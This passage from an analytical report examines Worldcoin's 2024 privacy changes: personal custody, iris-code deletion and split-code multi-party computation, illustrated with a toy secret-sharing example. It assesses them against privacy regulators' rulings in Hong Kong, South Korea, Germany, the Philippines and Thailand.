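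Both replies relied on changes that the project made in the spring of 2024, after both regulators had started investigating.

### Personal custody

In March 2024, Worldcoin replaced Data Custody, an option that let it store users' images, with personal custody, which stores the images on the user's own phone.

The Orb's images reach the phone through the project's servers. Blockchain News reports that the phone generates a pair of keys to encrypt the data, and the servers create more keys for a second layer of encryption. The Orb encrypts the images and sends them to the servers, the phone downloads them, and the servers delete their copy.

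Personal Custody is a clear improvement for anyone who would have agreed to Data Custody, because the project no longer keeps their pictures for years. The benefit is less obvious for people who would have declined. Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) acknowledges that the data was "previously" deleted by default. Those users now have a copy on a phone they could lose. In return, they can decide how it is used later, and Biometric Update noted that storing the data makes features such as Face Authentication possible.

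Personal custody does not remove the iris code from the project's systems.

### Deleting an iris code

On 9 April 2024 the project announced that users could "unverify" their World ID. The Block's *Worldcoin iris codes can be deleted upon request* (2024) explains the procedure. The World ID becomes invalid, and the project deletes the iris code after a six-month waiting period. The wait stops people from deleting their code and immediately collecting a second World ID. On the same day, the project also announced in-person checks that users were at least 18. It said both measures drew partly on questions from data protection authorities.

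The new procedure weakened the project's earlier case for keeping codes permanently. Someone who deletes her code can enrol again after six months, but she still has only one valid World ID at a time. BayLDA later argued that temporary storage was enough to stop people from repeatedly collecting tokens. With tokens priced at about US$2 each, it did not expect people to sign up repeatedly for income if they had to wait between sign-ups.

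A harder case is a banned user who wants to return to a website under a new World ID. BayLDA suggested that, before deleting a user's code, the project could ask connected websites whether any had blocked that user. It would then need to keep only the codes of people with an active ban. The Foundation objected that allowing deletion already made World ID less useful, and that a system based on consent would defeat its purpose.

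It is also unclear how long the deletion option lasted. In October 2024 the Foundation told BayLDA that the option had been available from 2 April to 8 May 2024. It said that it then deleted all the iris codes when it switched to a new storage system, and that it had no duty to delete the data that replaced them. Nobody who applied in those five weeks could have completed the six-month wait before the switch. Yet in a blog post that Biometric Update quoted in May, the project promised that unverifying would also delete the replacement data. BayLDA had been unable to confirm that the option worked, either before or after the switch.

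### Splitting the codes

The new storage system uses secure multi-party computation, a way for several parties to calculate something together without any of them seeing all the data. The project splits each stored iris code into "shares", which look like random numbers, and gives each share to a different holder. A holder can't learn anything about the code from one share alone.

This invented example uses a four-bit code and two holders. The arithmetic wraps around at ten, like a clock with ten hours, so 11 and −9 both become 1.

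| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, deleted after splitting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Holder A's share, chosen at random | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Holder B's share | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| New person's code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In each column, the two shares add up to the original bit. Holder A sees only a 7 in the first column, which fits a 0 just as well as a 1, depending on what Holder B has.

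The system needs to know how many bits of the new code differ from the original. One way to count them is to begin with the number of ones in the new code, which is two. Then subtract one wherever the original also has a 1, and add one wherever the original has a 1 but the new code has a 0. Because this involves only addition and subtraction, each holder can do it separately with its own share:

- Holder A calculates −7 + 2 + 5 − 9 = −9, which becomes 1.
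- Holder B calculates −4 + 8 + 6 − 2 = 8.
- Adding both results to the starting two gives 11, which becomes 1.

The codes differ in one bit, and neither holder had to rebuild the original to find this out.

The Worldcoin Foundation announced the system on 15 May 2024 under the label "perfect secrecy". The label fits a single share, since even unlimited computing power can't recover the code from random numbers alone. But the protection depends on the holders staying separate, because anyone with both shares can add them together to recover the code.

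In the version BayLDA described, the holders were TFH's German subsidiary and Worldcoin Europe, a subsidiary of the Foundation. Both worked on the Foundation's instructions and used Amazon as their cloud provider. The Foundation argued that it was neither allowed nor practically able to merge the shares, and pointed to a penalty clause in its contracts with the holders. BayLDA replied that the Foundation could change its instructions or waive the penalty, and that the contract with Amazon had no such clause. Both holders also still received each new person's code unsplit so that they could compare it with their shares.

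If the system works as described, it improves security, because a thief who copied one database would get nothing useful. BayLDA accepted that splitting might improve security but put off a detailed technical examination. The Foundation planned to add a third holder.

### How the codes were stored before

BayLDA found that the Foundation had stored iris codes as plain text from the launch on 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024, and reprimanded it. The Foundation had encryption and access controls and argued that its security went far beyond industry standards, but BayLDA considered these measures similar to those of an ordinary online shop. Encrypting a database protects the data if someone steals a hard drive, but the codes still had to be readable in the server's memory while the system compared them.

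BayLDA wanted stronger protection because the data stays sensitive for decades. An 18-year-old who signs up today may need protection for about 80 years, during which governments and laws may change. The regulator also warned that someone could partly reconstruct an iris image from a plain-text code, and that the image might reveal an eye disease such as a melanoma.

BayLDA's orders cover only the activities of the Foundation's European subsidiary, but the regulator described a single central database for all iris codes, so the project almost certainly stored the codes of people in Hong Kong and South Korea in the same way.

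The Foundation called its deletion of the plain-text codes voluntary. It had not been ordered to delete them at that point, but BayLDA had told the project in a letter of 23 December 2023 that its protection was inadequate.

### Were the safeguards in place when people were scanned?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | Worldcoin launches and stores iris codes as plain text |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | PCPD visits and searches the Hong Kong sites |
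| 29 February 2024 | PIPC opens its inquiry |
| March 2024 | Personal custody replaces Data Custody |
| April 2024 | Users can ask for deletion of their iris codes |
| 15 May 2024 | Foundation announces the split-code system |
| 22 May 2024 | PCPD orders scanning to stop |
| 6 September 2024 | South Korean count reaches 29,991 people scanned |
| 25 September 2024 | PIPC decides on the fines |

None of the three safeguards existed when the PCPD made its visits. Worldcoin introduced personal custody nearly two months after the searches, and the split-code system only a week before the ruling. Some of the 8,302 people scanned in Hong Kong may have signed up later under the new rules, but it is unclear whether scanning continued between the searches and the order.

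The project's argument about timing is stronger in South Korea. The figure of 29,991 reported by Fintech News Hong Kong runs to September 2024, so it could include people who signed up after all three changes.

People who had already signed up benefited from the split-code system from May onwards, because the Foundation converted their existing codes into shares. But withdrawing Data Custody did not by itself delete the pictures that earlier users had agreed to hand over.

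### Did Hong Kong overlook the safeguards?

Personal custody, code deletion and the split-code system would have addressed few of the PCPD's objections, although the Foundation was right that the PCPD's published findings do not discuss these safeguards.

Personal custody is the most relevant of these changes because it ended the storage of images for up to ten years, at least for new users. It does not address the finding that the project should not have collected the images at all. Splitting the codes improves security, but the PCPD had not announced a breach of its security rule. None of the safeguards would have helped people who could not read English understand the consent form.

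Deletion also doesn't help a newcomer whom the system refuses by mistake, because the code that wrongly matches hers belongs to someone else and she has no stored code of her own to delete.

The PCPD considered data minimisation and disagreed with the Foundation. Its main finding was that the project collected too much data. The Foundation's statement referred to the "humanness verification process", the narrower purpose that the PCPD had considered, and did not mention the Foundation's best argument, the check for repeat sign-ups.

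### Did South Korea clear the Orb?

TFH's reply is partly right. The PIPC did not ban the Orb, and TFH's own fine was for failing to make required disclosures about transferring data abroad. Several faults, including the lack of a Korean consent form, had also been at least partly fixed before the ruling.

The PIPC also found problems that better wording in a privacy notice would not have fixed, including the lack of a deletion procedure and weak age checks.

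TFH's claim that it had remedied the weaknesses is harder to judge. In September 2024 the PIPC still told the Foundation to provide deletion "effectively" and told TFH to verify ages in the app. These instructions suggest that the PIPC did not yet consider the matter settled, but they do not prove that the fixes had failed, because a regulator may order a company to do something it has recently started doing.

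TFH's strongest claim was that the decision confirmed the Orb's compliance with PIPA. But under the decision, the project can lawfully use the Orb in South Korea only if it meets conditions that the PIPC had just found it had not met. The PIPC also rejected the claim most important to the project's legal position, that iris codes are anonymous.

### The PIPC's later checks

The PIPC reviewed compliance with its orders in December 2025, more than a year after TFH had said the problems were fixed. It found that organisations had carried out 103 of 108 measures or submitted plans to do so, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025). MLex (2025) mentioned the Worldcoin and TFH orders in a separate group of five cases, apparently the five still outstanding.

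The PIPC's next review was more favourable. In May 2026 it announced that Worldcoin and TFH had introduced procedures to check children's ages and had improved how they obtained consent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission*. The PIPC said it would continue to monitor how the service operated.

This is good evidence that the project changed its procedures, but weaker evidence that the changes work. The PIPC reported on-site inspections at two other companies, SK Telecom and the recruitment firm Incruit, but did not mention one at Worldcoin. The review's headline figure, 211 of 222 measures, also includes cases where an organisation had only submitted a plan, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission announced Worldcoin's implementation of corrective orders following inspections* (2026).

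The report gives age checks and consent as examples, so the PIPC may have checked other changes too. It does not mention deletion, the notices about transfers abroad, the rule against using iris data for new purposes, or what happened to the codes that the Foundation had collected without valid consent. The review therefore supports TFH's claim, made 20 months earlier, to have fixed some of the faults, but not the broader claim that the PIPC had found the Orb compliant in 2024.

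### Later rulings elsewhere

Regulators in other countries have not accepted these safeguards as sufficient. In December 2024 BayLDA acknowledged the project's improvements but held that the shares were still personal data, since the system used them to recognise people. It ordered the Foundation to erase the codes and shares collected through its European business since the launch, and to obtain explicit consent before keeping such data in future. The company said it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator announced an order for TFH to stop processing data there, partly because it considered that offering payment had undermined people's consent, a problem that none of the three safeguards addresses. In November 2025, 18 months after the Foundation had begun splitting its codes, Thailand's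 regulator ordered the project's local operation to stop collecting iris scans and delete the data of about 1.2 million people.
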